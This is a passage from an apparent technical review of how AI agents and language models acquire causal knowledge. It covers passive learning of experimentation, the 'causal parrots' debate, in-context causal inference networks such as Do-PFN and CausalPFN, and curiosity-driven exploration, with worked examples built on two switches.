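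Yamin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. The classifier did no better than chance when the agents first reached the fork, because the corridor is the same whether or not the controls are swapped. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time, but it stayed at chance for the agent without memory. The agents had to find out by moving up or down and seeing where they went, which is a small experiment, although their reward depended only on reaching the correct end quickly.

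A second theorem gives conditions under which one can read the effects of each action from the agent's memory. It assumes that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on a rich set of one-step test goals. Most of the conclusion is already contained in this assumption, because making those predictions amounts to knowing what the action does next. In the maze, a network that used a recurrent agent's memory to predict the next position at the fork was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always naming the most common position. For the agent that saw its last few positions and actions, the network was wrong 33% of the time, compared with 47% for the same baseline, although this agent reached the right end more often than the recurrent one. Among the agents that had to work out the version for themselves, better performance therefore did not go with a more readable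 model.

### What is causal about the model

A transition function belongs to the interventional level if choosing an action is an intervention. Actions can naturally be read as interventions in the environments of the 2025 theorem, because the agent sees the whole state and there are no hidden confounders. Nayebi states this condition explicitly. If the probabilities of the next state given an action differ slightly from those given do(action), perhaps because of a weak confounder, the difference adds to the error of the recovered model.

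Under this condition, an agent that reaches many multi-step goals must have information that observational records cannot supply without further assumptions. We cannot tell from the theorem whether that information came from experiments or from the agent's designers. A transition function is also not enough to answer every causal question. Nayebi proves that it does not generally determine counterfactuals, and Richens and colleagues point out that it may not determine which of two variables in the same state causes the other.

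The two switches illustrate this last point. Suppose they are in a box, and the agent can either shake the box or wait. Shaking resets both switches, and waiting leaves them unchanged. In model A, a shake sets X at random and Y copies X with a 20% error rate. In model B, a shake sets Y at random and X copies Y with the same error rate. In both models, a shake leaves both switches on 40% of the time and both off 40% of the time. An agent that knows these numbers can pursue any goal as well as possible without knowing which switch copies the other. For example, if it needs both switches on, it keeps shaking until they are, which takes two and a half shakes on average.

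If somebody now glues X in the "on" position, Y will be on after 80% of shakes in model A but only 50% in model B. An agent has to know the difference between the models to adapt to such changes, but not to reach new goals in the original box. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

How much more the agent must learn depends on what it can do. If it could also set X directly and see how Y responds, the effect of X on Y would be part of the transition function, and the agent would have to learn it to bet well on Y. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge agents need to reach many goals.

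## Can a system learn to experiment from records of other people's experiments?

A student can learn from a textbook that smoking causes cancer, and can also learn how to run a trial, a method the student can use to investigate questions that nobody has answered yet. The mathematics behind the causal critique limits what a learner can infer from a set of records about the system that produced them. It doesn't rule out learning a method from records of some systems and then using it to experiment on a different one.

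Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that passive training can teach a system how to experiment. Suppose the records show an expert working on many different causal systems, each time setting every variable once to see what happens, then setting whichever variable best serves some goal. The first step is a fixed routine, so a network that has learned to copy the expert should carry it out on a new system too. The network then has the results of its own interventions, which is all the information it needs. It still has to learn how the expert uses the results to choose a variable, but the records contain many examples of this. Because the expert also has to find out how each system works, the network is less likely to make the errors that come from copying someone better informed.

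In the two-switch example, suppose the expert tests both switches in the first phase, then in the second earns a point if X is on but loses 0.1 points for setting Y. If all the records come from models A and C, setting Y never helps, so the expert never sets it in the second phase. A network trained to copy the expert from these records and then placed in a model B world will find in its tests that X follows Y. It will set Y in the second phase if it has learned to use whatever worked in the tests, but not if it has learned that Y is useless. The argument allows either outcome, so we have to train a network to find out which occurs.

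### A link that never appears in training

Lampinen and colleagues trained a network by behavioural cloning on recorded games with five variables, A to E. In each game, a program generated a new causal graph and new strengths for its arrows. The player had five moves for exploring, each setting one variable to 4 or −4, and then had to make a named variable as large as possible. The network never acted during training.

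In all the training games, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test games, the strongest influence on E ran through D. In the harder of two versions, the best way to raise E was to set D, which had never helped in training. Each variable had its own input and output in the network, so the network was not built to treat the variables as interchangeable. It still earned close to the best possible reward.

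A simpler rule could explain this. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with four such rules. Two use the test results. One repeats the move after which the target was highest, and the other sets the variable that changed the target most, reversing the sign if the target fell. The remaining two choose the variable with the steepest regression slope on the target, one controlling for the other variables and one not.

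These rules often, but not always, give the expert's move. In these games, any negative value a variable would take is reduced to a fifth. Suppose B affects E with a weight of 1.5 and C affects it with a weight of 1, and the player happened to test B at −4 and C at 4. Ignoring noise, E goes to −1.2 (a fifth of −6) in the first test and to 4 in the second. Both test-based rules therefore give C, although setting B to 4 would have raised E to 6. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any of the four rules.

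As a control, the researchers removed the exploratory moves from both training and testing. Some networks went straight to the goal, while others could first watch samples from the untouched system. The networks that watched did better than those that went straight to the goal, but both groups did much worse than networks that could intervene. The networks had therefore learned a method from the passive records, but they still had to act to learn about each new graph.

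The method also depended on variety in the records. The original training games could use 1,277 different graph structures. With only 428, the network generalised less well to the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit. Networks trained only on linear systems performed better when the form of the effects changed, earning over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear systems.

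Testing every variable is impractical in larger systems. In a second version with ten variables, only five mattered in any game, and a cue marked which ones. The expert tested only those five. The network quickly learned to test only the marked variables, once each, even for sets of five that it had never seen together. This is a modest kind of adaptation, because the network didn't have to work out which variables might be relevant.

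### What explanations add

In a more complex task, the player saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The player earned a reward by picking the object that was unique in one of these properties, but wasn't told which property counted. A magic wand could change one property of an object, so the player could, for example, make an object unique in colour and see whether picking it earned the reward. Passively trained networks learned to do this and then used the results in a final round without the wand. They also succeeded with new combinations of features and a harder arrangement of the objects. But they learned much less well unless they were also trained to predict explanations, such as that the hidden property is shape and this object is uniquely square.

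Explanations had an even larger effect when the records were completely confounded. In another set of games, which involved no experimenting, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. The explanations mentioned only one. When a different object was later unique in each property, the networks chose by the property the explanations had named. The explanations helped with confounding only because whoever wrote them had already chosen the property. Explanations that named the wrong one would presumably have influenced the networks just as much.

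Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They turned the wand game into words and gave the model four complete games as examples. The examples used only two of the three hidden properties, and the model then had to play a game that used the third. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success with the two familiar properties but did not generalise to the third. When the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the final choice, the model still did far better than the 25% expected from guessing.

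Chinchilla had a lot of help. For each condition, the researchers used the best of ten sets of examples, judged by performance on the two familiar properties. The expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. In a variant, the expert stopped once it had found the answer, so when texture was the held-out property, the examples never included a test of texture. Performance on texture was then drastically worse. Chinchilla could therefore follow an experimental routine and draw a new conclusion from the results, but there is little evidence that it could have designed the routine.

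Lampinen and colleagues point out that their graphs were small and had no loops, that few experiments were possible, and that each network had the right number of inputs and outputs for its task. The networks also had an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. The researchers do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

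### Text as a record of interventions

Language models learn from text that includes scientific articles and accounts of debugging, which report what somebody changed and what happened next. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, experimental results are still interventional data even if the reader did not run the experiment.

In the two-switch example, an ordinary record shows only that X was on and Y was on. A lab report describes an experiment in which somebody turned X on a hundred times and Y came on 81 times. A system that learns to predict what follows the words "we turned X on" is estimating something close to P(Y=1|do(X=1)), because the words mark X as set from outside. This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns data in which nobody sets anything. However, the estimate depends on the quality of the reports. If people write up only the experiments in which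 Y came on, the system will learn an exaggerated effect.

Text also contains explicit causal conclusions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the example of a textbook passage that might say that intervening on the middle oscillator in a coupled chain decouples the two ends. Text can therefore supply a model with the results of experiments, conclusions about causes, and examples of how to investigate.

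Pearl's 2023 concession was about text of this kind. In the Amstat News interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said he had to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for causal information in the training text. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a captain's signal would be alive if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl compared this to learning from teachers who learned from books and cannot experiment for themselves.

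Pearl's concession was limited, because he still maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge. He said that a user would have to prompt it from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad, because "It won't generalize." He also thought that a network trained on data from actual firing squads, instead of on text, could not even understand the question. According to a summary of a later podcast, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors".

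### The causal parrots argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) turn the idea that models cite causal information into a formal conjecture. Their example is the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth plausibly explains. Data on chocolate and laureates alone cannot show that wealth is behind both, but someone can write that explanation in an article.

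"Causal Parrots" calls a structural causal model "meta" if its observational data answer interventional questions about another model. The process that produces encyclopedia articles is roughly a meta model of the world the articles describe. The paper conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot", which repeats causal facts without understanding them.

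Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this. To prove it, they would have to identify the meta model behind the training data, show that the causal facts are the answers that best satisfy the training objective, and show that language models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least extremely hard, so they tested only the third. The older models they tested answered so unreliably that the paper calls them weak parrots.

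One of their own results fits the conjecture poorly. They asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 about short causal chains between made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, about which no text could contain facts. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, while GPT-3 got none right without worked examples. One could reply that GPT-4 had learned from text that a cause of a cause is itself a cause, and applied that rule. But if general rules of inference count as recited facts, it is hard to see what result could refute the conjecture.

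### Tests that separate reciting from investigating

If models recite causal facts, they should do better on facts that occur more often in their training data. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) tested this with models whose training data are public. On average, correct causal relations appeared 12 times as often as incorrect ones, and accuracy rose strongly with the number of occurrences. But *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no benefit from the relevant text merely being in a model's training data. The two findings are compatible if recall takes many repetitions. The 2025 paper cites research that puts the number at over a hundred.

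A model that only recites should also fail on causal graphs published after it was trained. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, first showed that models such as GPT-4 have memorised several popular test graphs. Given a graph's name and its list of variables, the models could reproduce every arrow in three of them. The researchers then tested models on new graphs from studies published after the models' training cutoff. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both missing and false arrows lower them. A common method of questioning a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, one of the memorised graphs, about 0.55 on a new graph for Alzheimer's disease, and 0.05 on a new graph with 63 variables.

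This is a large drop, much as the parrots argument predicts. However, on the Alzheimer's graph the language model was given no data and still did about as well as the best statistical method that used data. Combining the two kinds of method raised the score to as much as 0.73. Models can evidently combine pieces of general medical knowledge, which takes more than reciting a whole graph, but they may still be reciting its individual arrows.

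These tests only measure what models already know. To find out whether a model has learned how to investigate, one has to give it an unfamiliar system and let it act. A model that has learned this should do much better with experiments than without, whereas acting should not help much if the model only recites what it knows.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), models investigated an invented machine by testing whatever combinations of four objects they chose. Two of the objects were "nexioms", and depending on the game, the machine turned on either when both were present or when at least one was. GPT-5 identified both the nexioms and the rule in 46 of 48 games, and a weaker model, deepseek-chat, did so in 12. Random guessing among the 32 possible answers would succeed in one or two. GPT-5 could not have read the answers anywhere, but it may well have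 read about the method, because psychologists have used a nearly identical machine for decades.

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, built more elaborate hidden systems and compared agents with models that had to guess without data. The 17 guessing models got 38% to 58% of the main tasks right, while the best agent with access to data got 94%. This gap does not measure the value of experiments alone, because the guessing models answered a larger set of tasks and the agents could request observational data as well as run experiments. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues gave machine controls realistic names but assigned their causal roles at random, so textbook knowledge was a poor guide. The best model met the standard for both repairing and explaining the fault in 43% of these systems, far more than models that only recited causal facts should have managed.

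Roy and Parbhoo (2026) make a more recent sceptical argument in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, which considers models that have to infer a causal graph from written statements about correlations. For large graphs, the text for a right answer and the text for a wrong one can be almost identical. They prove that a network cannot give two such texts very different scores if training leaves its internal features nearly unchanged. But training can change those features a great deal, and the theorem does not cover that case.

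Their main example is also mistaken, because it relies on telling a chain from a fork by correlations, which is impossible. As a workaround, they propose asking the language model what would happen under various interventions and combining its answers outside the model. Nobody actually intervenes, so the procedure may make better use of the model's knowledge but cannot supply missing evidence.

The results with hidden systems are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat causal facts. But they don't show that the models learned to experiment from records, because current models also go through reinforcement learning, often on tasks where they use tools and see the results. Chinchilla, which had no such training, needed worked examples of a very simple routine. A direct test would be to give the same hidden systems to a current model before and after its reinforcement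 learning.

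## Can a trained network infer causes from interventions shown in its context?

It is hard to tell where a language model's causal knowledge came from, because nobody can list everything in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network from scratch on causal systems that a program generates. They then know exactly what the training data contained and can test the network on new systems. The network has to use in-context learning, which means adapting to the information in its current input while its weights stay fixed. Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to do this by copying an expert, but researchers can also train networks to do it directly.

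### Reinforcement learning over random graphs

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network by trial and error. Each game had a causal graph with five variables, in which every possible arrow had a strength of 1, −1 or 0 (no arrow). This gives 59,049 graphs, and they kept 408 of them for testing. One variable was always hidden and could act as a confounder.

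In each of the first four steps of a game, the agent picked a variable and saw what happened when the program set it to 5. In the fifth step, the program set one visible variable to −5, told the agent which one, and rewarded it with the value of whichever variable it chose. On average, choosing at random scores −1.25, and choosing any variable other than the one at −5 scores about 0. To score higher, the agent has to work out which variables respond to the one that was set.

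Other agents never saw an intervention during the first four steps. When one of them picked a variable, the program showed it a natural case in which that variable equaled 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared these agents with the best possible player who knows every correlation and treats it as causal. Suppose A lowers B by one unit for each unit of A, and the program sets B to −5. In natural cases with B at −5, A averages 2.5, so this player expects the same here. But setting B doesn't affect A, so A stays near 0.

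The agent that picked its own natural cases beat this player (p = 0.00006). Its advantage came entirely from games in which some other variable affected the one set to −5, the games where correlations mislead. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to derive the effects of interventions from observational data, as one can with Pearl's rules.

The agent had help from its training, so this may not be the counterexample to the causal critique that it appears to be. As the paper describes the graphs, arrows run only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. An agent that learned this during training would know the direction of every link before a test game began. The agent had also played millions of games in which its reward depended on the result of an intervention.

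Agents that could intervene did only slightly better overall (p = 0.06), but clearly better when a hidden confounder affected the variable in the final question (p = 0.00001), as expected. Agents that chose their own tests also beat agents given randomly chosen tests, although this may not have taken much planning. Four random tests cover only 2.7 of the four visible variables on average, so an agent gains a lot by never testing the same variable twice.

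In a third setting, the final question was counterfactual, because it reused the random noise from the previous step. Agents trained in this setting earned more reward than the intervening agents, but only when the noise determined which of several otherwise equal variables was highest.

### From a table of data to a causal graph

These agents never had to say what the graph was. Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, trained a network called CSIvA to output it:

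1. A program draws a random causal graph, along with random rules for how each variable depends on its direct causes.
2. It generates a table of cases from this system. In some cases nothing is set from outside, and in others the program sets one variable chosen at random. An extra entry marks which variable, if any, it set.
3. The network reads the whole table and goes through the possible arrows one at a time, giving each a probability that takes its earlier answers into account.
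4. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct graph becomes more probable, and the program draws another system.

The researchers then fix the weights and give the network a table from a new system. An ideal network trained this way would assign each graph the correct probability given the table, assuming the new system comes from the same distribution as the training systems. If several graphs fit the table, the network should spread its probability over them.

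Ke and colleagues tested CSIvA on three published causal networks. The table gives the total number of missing and false arrows in the predicted graph.

| Method | Asia (8 variables) | Sachs (11 variables) | Child (20 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting no arrows at all | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Best of the other methods | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| CSIvA | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The test data came from simulations of these networks, including simulated interventions, not from the original measurements. In further tests on generated graphs, CSIvA's errors fell almost steadily as the share of interventional cases rose from 0 to 100%. Hiding which variable the program had set added less than one error per graph on average. But when Ke and colleagues varied the density of the graphs or the shape of the probabilities between training and testing, no single training setting worked best in every test.

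CSIvA needs training systems with known causal graphs. *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (Xu, Mameche and Vreeken, 2026) trains a network called TabOrder without them. TabOrder puts the variables in a table in order, predicts missing entries using only earlier variables, and learns which orders predict best. In a chain X → Y → Z, an ordinary predictor of Y will use Z as a clue. When Xu and colleagues changed how Z depends on Y, TabPFN, a widely used network for predicting table entries, failed to predict Y accurately. TabOrder stayed accurate because it had placed Z after Y and so did not use Z to predict Y. The theory behind TabOrder assumes that no common causes are hidden and that each variable is a sum of smooth effects plus independent noise.

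The procedure such networks carry out internally is less clear. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it performs exactly one step of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs. Stacking copies of this transformer reproduces the algorithm's whole run, including its wrong answers. The ordinary attention models they trained did not reliably learn the step, and did not transfer to larger graphs. A transformer can therefore run a causal-discovery algorithm, but training may not find the weights it needs.

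### Estimating effects from records alone

Two networks published in 2025 go further by estimating the effects of a treatment from new data that contains no interventions. Like TabPFN, both take a whole dataset as context.

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a network on millions of simulated causal models. For each one, a program generates a table of observational records, then intervenes on the treatment in the same model. The network is trained to predict the resulting outcome from the records, the treatment and what was true of the case before the intervention. In use, it receives only those three inputs. The network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

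Across six kinds of causal structure, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that knew the true graph. A version trained on the same simulated models to predict ordinary observed outcomes did much worse, so Do-PFN's advantage over that version came from training on simulated interventions.

Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained CausalPFN only on systems without hidden confounders. Their program takes a table, chooses some columns as background facts, and uses two other columns as each person's expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the background facts sets the person's chance of treatment. The network sees only the outcome for the treatment the person received, and must estimate the expected outcome under either treatment. On 310 benchmark datasets, CausalPFN averaged a rank of 2.3 for estimating how effects vary between people, compared with 3.6 for the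 next best method.

### How the training systems supply the assumptions

The causal hierarchy theorem implies that many causal models fit the same observational data but predict different effects of interventions. Do-PFN and CausalPFN can still estimate these effects because training gives them a prior over the possible models.

Suppose we train a network on a mixture of models A, B and C of the two switches. We then show it a huge table of the switches' states, recorded without anyone setting them, and ask how likely Y is to be on if we set X to 1. The answer is 0.8 in model A and 0.5 in the other two. All three models fit the table equally well, so the best the network can do is average their answers, weighted by how common each model was in training. If half the training systems were model A, it should answer 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

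Suppose the context also includes ten interventions that set X to 1, and Y comes on in eight of them. This result is 6.9 times as likely in model A as in B or C, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 87%, and the best answer becomes 0.76. The table gives the best answers for other training mixtures.

| Share of model A in training | Records only | After 10 trials, Y on in 8 | After 100 trials, Y on in 80 |
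|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the network sees only records, its answer depends entirely on the training mixture. After a hundred trials, the mixture hardly matters as long as it included the true model. If it didn't, even an ideal learner would have to treat the 80 successes as an extraordinary coincidence and keep answering 0.5.

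Balazadeh and colleagues prove a general version of the point about records. Given enough records, an ideal network's estimates converge on the true effects for almost all systems in its training distribution if and only if that distribution makes the effects identifiable. CausalPFN's training distribution makes them identifiable by excluding hidden confounders. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell point out in *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) that observational data cannot be used to check the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) reports experiments that train networks on different distributions of causal models and measure how often each network can determine an effect as the dataset grows.

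Do-PFN's training systems include hidden confounders, so its training distribution doesn't guarantee that effects are identifiable. Robertson and colleagues prove only that training brings its predictions as close as possible to the true ones on average over the simulated models, and they say this does not make every effect estimable. In their tests on systems with a hidden confounder, Do-PFN gave suitably wide ranges of possible outcomes, but the width of these ranges must depend on how common and how strong hidden confounders were in its training.

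Both networks' training included the answers to interventional questions, so neither network is a passive predictor in the causal critique's sense. The designers could supply these answers because they had written the causal models themselves.

### Accuracy outside the training systems

A real dataset may come from a kind of system that the simulations left out. Balazadeh and colleagues examined this problem by training CausalPFN on one family of mathematical functions and testing it on another. It became severely overconfident, with the true effects falling outside its stated ranges far too often. Widening the ranges until they fitted the observed outcomes removed the overconfidence in their tests. However, this correction could not reveal a hidden confounder. A network that assumed model A of the two switches when model C was true would still pass a check against the observed outcomes.

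In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a newer network, CausalFM, on 40 simulated systems. They kept the cases and the true effects fixed and changed only the extra information the methods received, which could be the confounder, two proxies for it, an instrument, or a variable through which the treatment works. They also tested a two-part method in which an analyst picks the right formula for the available information and TabPFN estimates the quantities in it.

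The two-part method had the lowest error in three of the four situations, and CausalFM had the lowest when an instrument was available. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Do-PFN and CausalPFN, because their inputs didn't indicate that a column was an instrument or a proxy. But that disadvantage didn't apply when the confounder was visible, which is the situation CausalPFN's training was designed for, and the two-part method still had the lowest error there.

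Jung and colleagues then reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome. This left the true treatment effects unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the true effects, Do-PFN's estimates followed the change poorly. Averaging errors over many datasets could hide both problems.

Results on more realistic data varied widely. On one benchmark with real background facts and simulated treatments and outcomes, the mean squared error was 3.2 for CausalPFN, 23.6 for CausalFM and 31.5 for Do-PFN, compared with 1.1 for the best two-part method. On one version of a job-training dataset, CausalPFN had the lowest error, and Do-PFN's was seven times as large. Both benchmarks assume that the recorded facts account for all confounding, as CausalPFN's training does. Do-PFN has to allow for hidden confounders, which may explain part of the gap between the two models.

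These results are less favourable than the overview by Stith and colleagues, who say such networks match or outperform the leading methods and outperform general table predictors applied to causal problems. The difference may partly reflect progress in the general predictors, since Jung and colleagues used a version of TabPFN from September 2026. The theory is also incomplete. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) reports that earlier work on these causal networks proved at best that their estimates converge on the truth, without describing how the errors behave as the data grow.

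Real data rarely come with known effects. Robertson and colleagues used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law-school students, but simulated the "true" effects from a widely accepted causal graph. Jung and colleagues instead used real outcomes from three randomised trials. They used the networks to estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before the treatment began, such as earlier earnings, where the true effect must be zero. In a trial of bonuses for unemployed people in Illinois, the mean squared error was 0.002 for CausalFM, 0.005 for CausalPFN and 0.125 for Do-PFN.

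This test can show that a network reports effects that don't exist. It reveals little about how a network handles confounding, because the trials assigned treatment at random. A harder test would compare a network's estimate from confounded real-life records with the result of an experiment on the same population.

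## What makes an agent choose informative experiments?

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned to choose useful interventions because their reward depended on how they answered a later question about cause and effect. Most agents never face such a question. They are rewarded for good results, and once an agent finds an action that works, it has little reason to test the others.

### Why reward can leave causes undiscovered

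In one version of the switch game, an agent earns a point whenever Y is on and loses 0.1 points each time it touches X. Suppose it considers model A (X causes Y) and model C (a hidden cause drives both) equally likely, and always takes the action it currently expects to earn more. Turning X on has an expected score of 0.55 points and leaving it alone 0.5, so the agent turns X on. If Y stays off, the probability of model A drops from 50% to 29%. The expected score for turning X on falls to 0.49, and the agent stops. From then on it only watches, and because untouched switches behave the same way in both models, watching never gives it a reason to try again. If model A is true, the agent stops after the first try in 20% of cases, and eventually stops in about 37%.

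*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which one action always pays half a point and another pays one point three quarters of the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that tries each action once and then always picks the one with the better average will abandon the second action forever in a quarter of cases. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), such failures are typical for this kind of learner and remain fairly likely even if it starts with many samples of each action.

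Algorithms can overlook actions whose only benefit is information. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes a choice among 100 options, one of which gives no reward but reveals the rewards of all the others. Many standard algorithms ignore that option because it never has the highest expected reward.

An agent can be right to stop experimenting early. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reviews proofs that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, even the best possible strategy may never find out which option is better. To get an agent to learn causes it has no immediate use for, we probably have to reward learning itself.

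### Five signals for exploration

Researchers encourage an agent to choose informative experiments by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates for itself, to the task reward. The total reward is r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic, where β sets the weight given to exploration. In the table, o is the agent's current observation, a is its action, and o′ is its next observation.

| Signal | Formula | What it favours |
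|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | −log p(o′\|o, a) | Outcomes the agent thought unlikely |
| Novelty | min d(o′, m), over stored observations m | Observations unlike any in memory |
| Learning progress | previous model's expected error − current model's error | Outcomes the agent is getting better at predicting |
| Expected information gain | H(o′\|a) − average of H(o′\|h, a) over hypotheses h | Actions on whose results the hypotheses disagree |
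| Empowerment | max I(a; o′), over ways of choosing a | Situations in which the agent can control what it observes |

Here d is a distance, H is entropy (uncertainty in bits), and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another. The formulas for novelty and learning progress follow *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025). Each signal has other versions.

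Agents can learn useful behavior from prediction error alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, rewarding them only for results they had failed to predict. One version scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games. This partly reflects how people design games, since progress usually brings new sights. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks produces less familiar patterns.

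### The noisy television

Such an agent may watch television static forever without learning anything, because each frame is unpredictable and the prediction error never falls. Rewarding novelty has the same weakness because no two frames are alike. In a test from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent without one, but its success rate fell by only about 11%.

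One way to keep a curious agent from fixating on random noise is to measure prediction error only on features that its actions can affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails when the agent can control the source of the noise, such as a noisy TV with a remote, because the noise then depends on its actions.

Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap in principle, because a model does not get better at predicting random noise. Hou and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. When they added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, the share of positions and speeds that their learning-progress agent visited fell from 77% to 67%. For an agent rewarded when several prediction models disagreed, the share fell from 91% to 61%. The learning-progress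 agent therefore explored less than the other agent without noise and only slightly more with it, and the results varied a lot between the five runs.

Television static also adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent can't choose what appears on the screen. A remote control that can only turn the static on and off adds at most one bit.

### What one experiment is worth

The two switches are a good way to see how information gain differs from surprise. Suppose again that models A and C are equally likely. If the agent sets X to 1, Y comes on with probability 0.8 in model A and 0.5 in model C, or 0.65 on average. The uncertainty about Y is then H(0.65) = 0.934 bits. Even if the agent knew the true model, it would still be uncertain about Y, by H(0.8) = 0.722 bits in model A and H(0.5) = 1 bit in model C. The average of these is 0.861 bits, and the expected information gain is the difference:

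0.934 − 0.861 = 0.073 bits

If the agent sets Y instead, X is on half the time in both models, so the result doesn't help distinguish them. Observing without intervening doesn't help either, because the two models produce the same records.

| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching both switches | 1.722 | 1.722 | 0 |
| Setting X | 0.934 | 0.861 | 0.073 |
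| Setting Y | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise would rank watching first, setting Y second, and the only useful experiment last. Like a noisy television, the first two actions produce outcomes that are unpredictable but uninformative.

The best experiment depends on which hypotheses the agent is considering. If we add model B (Y causes X) and make all three models equally likely, setting X and setting Y each provide 0.064 bits of information on average. Once trials on X have ruled out model A, further trials on X provide no information, while setting Y provides an average of 0.073 bits.

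### Active causal discovery

In Bayesian active causal discovery, the learner gives each candidate causal model a probability, performs the intervention with the highest expected information gain, updates the probabilities, and repeats. Tong and Koller (2001), in *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks*, found that choosing experiments this way substantially reduced the number of observations needed.

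*Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) presents a method for choosing both which variable to set and what value to give it. The value makes no difference with the switches, but it matters with a drug, because a small change in dose may have an effect too small to distinguish from noise. The method recovered causal models better than earlier methods did on artificial systems and a simulated gene network. However, it assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which rules out model C. If model C were true, an agent using the method would find that Y does not respond to X and wrongly conclude that Y causes X.

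Choosing the best next experiment at each step doesn't always produce the best series of experiments. *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees* shows that, for some tree-shaped graphs, choosing this way can require exponentially more interventions than necessary. An agent can also seek the wrong information. In a simulated rule-discovery task from *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an agent that sought information about quantities within each model, but not about which model was true, still had two plausible rules left after 32 trials.

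These calculations are slow for large systems, and some newer methods train a network to choose experiments directly. In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on simulated systems with known causal graphs. After each intervention, a second network estimated the graph from all the data so far, and the reward was the improvement in that estimate. With a fixed number of interventions, the trained network's choices led to better estimates than other strategies did, including on systems larger than those in training. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* instead learns from comparisons between possible interventions. On a benchmark with five variables, its median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a Bayesian method that used the same number of interventions.

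### Causal curiosity

All these methods start with a list of variables that the learner can set. In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated three-fingered robot blocks that differed in mass, size and shape, without telling it about these properties. They wanted it to find actions whose results depend on only one property. For example, whether a block moves when pushed depends on both its mass and its friction with the floor, but whether it rises when lifted depends only on its mass.

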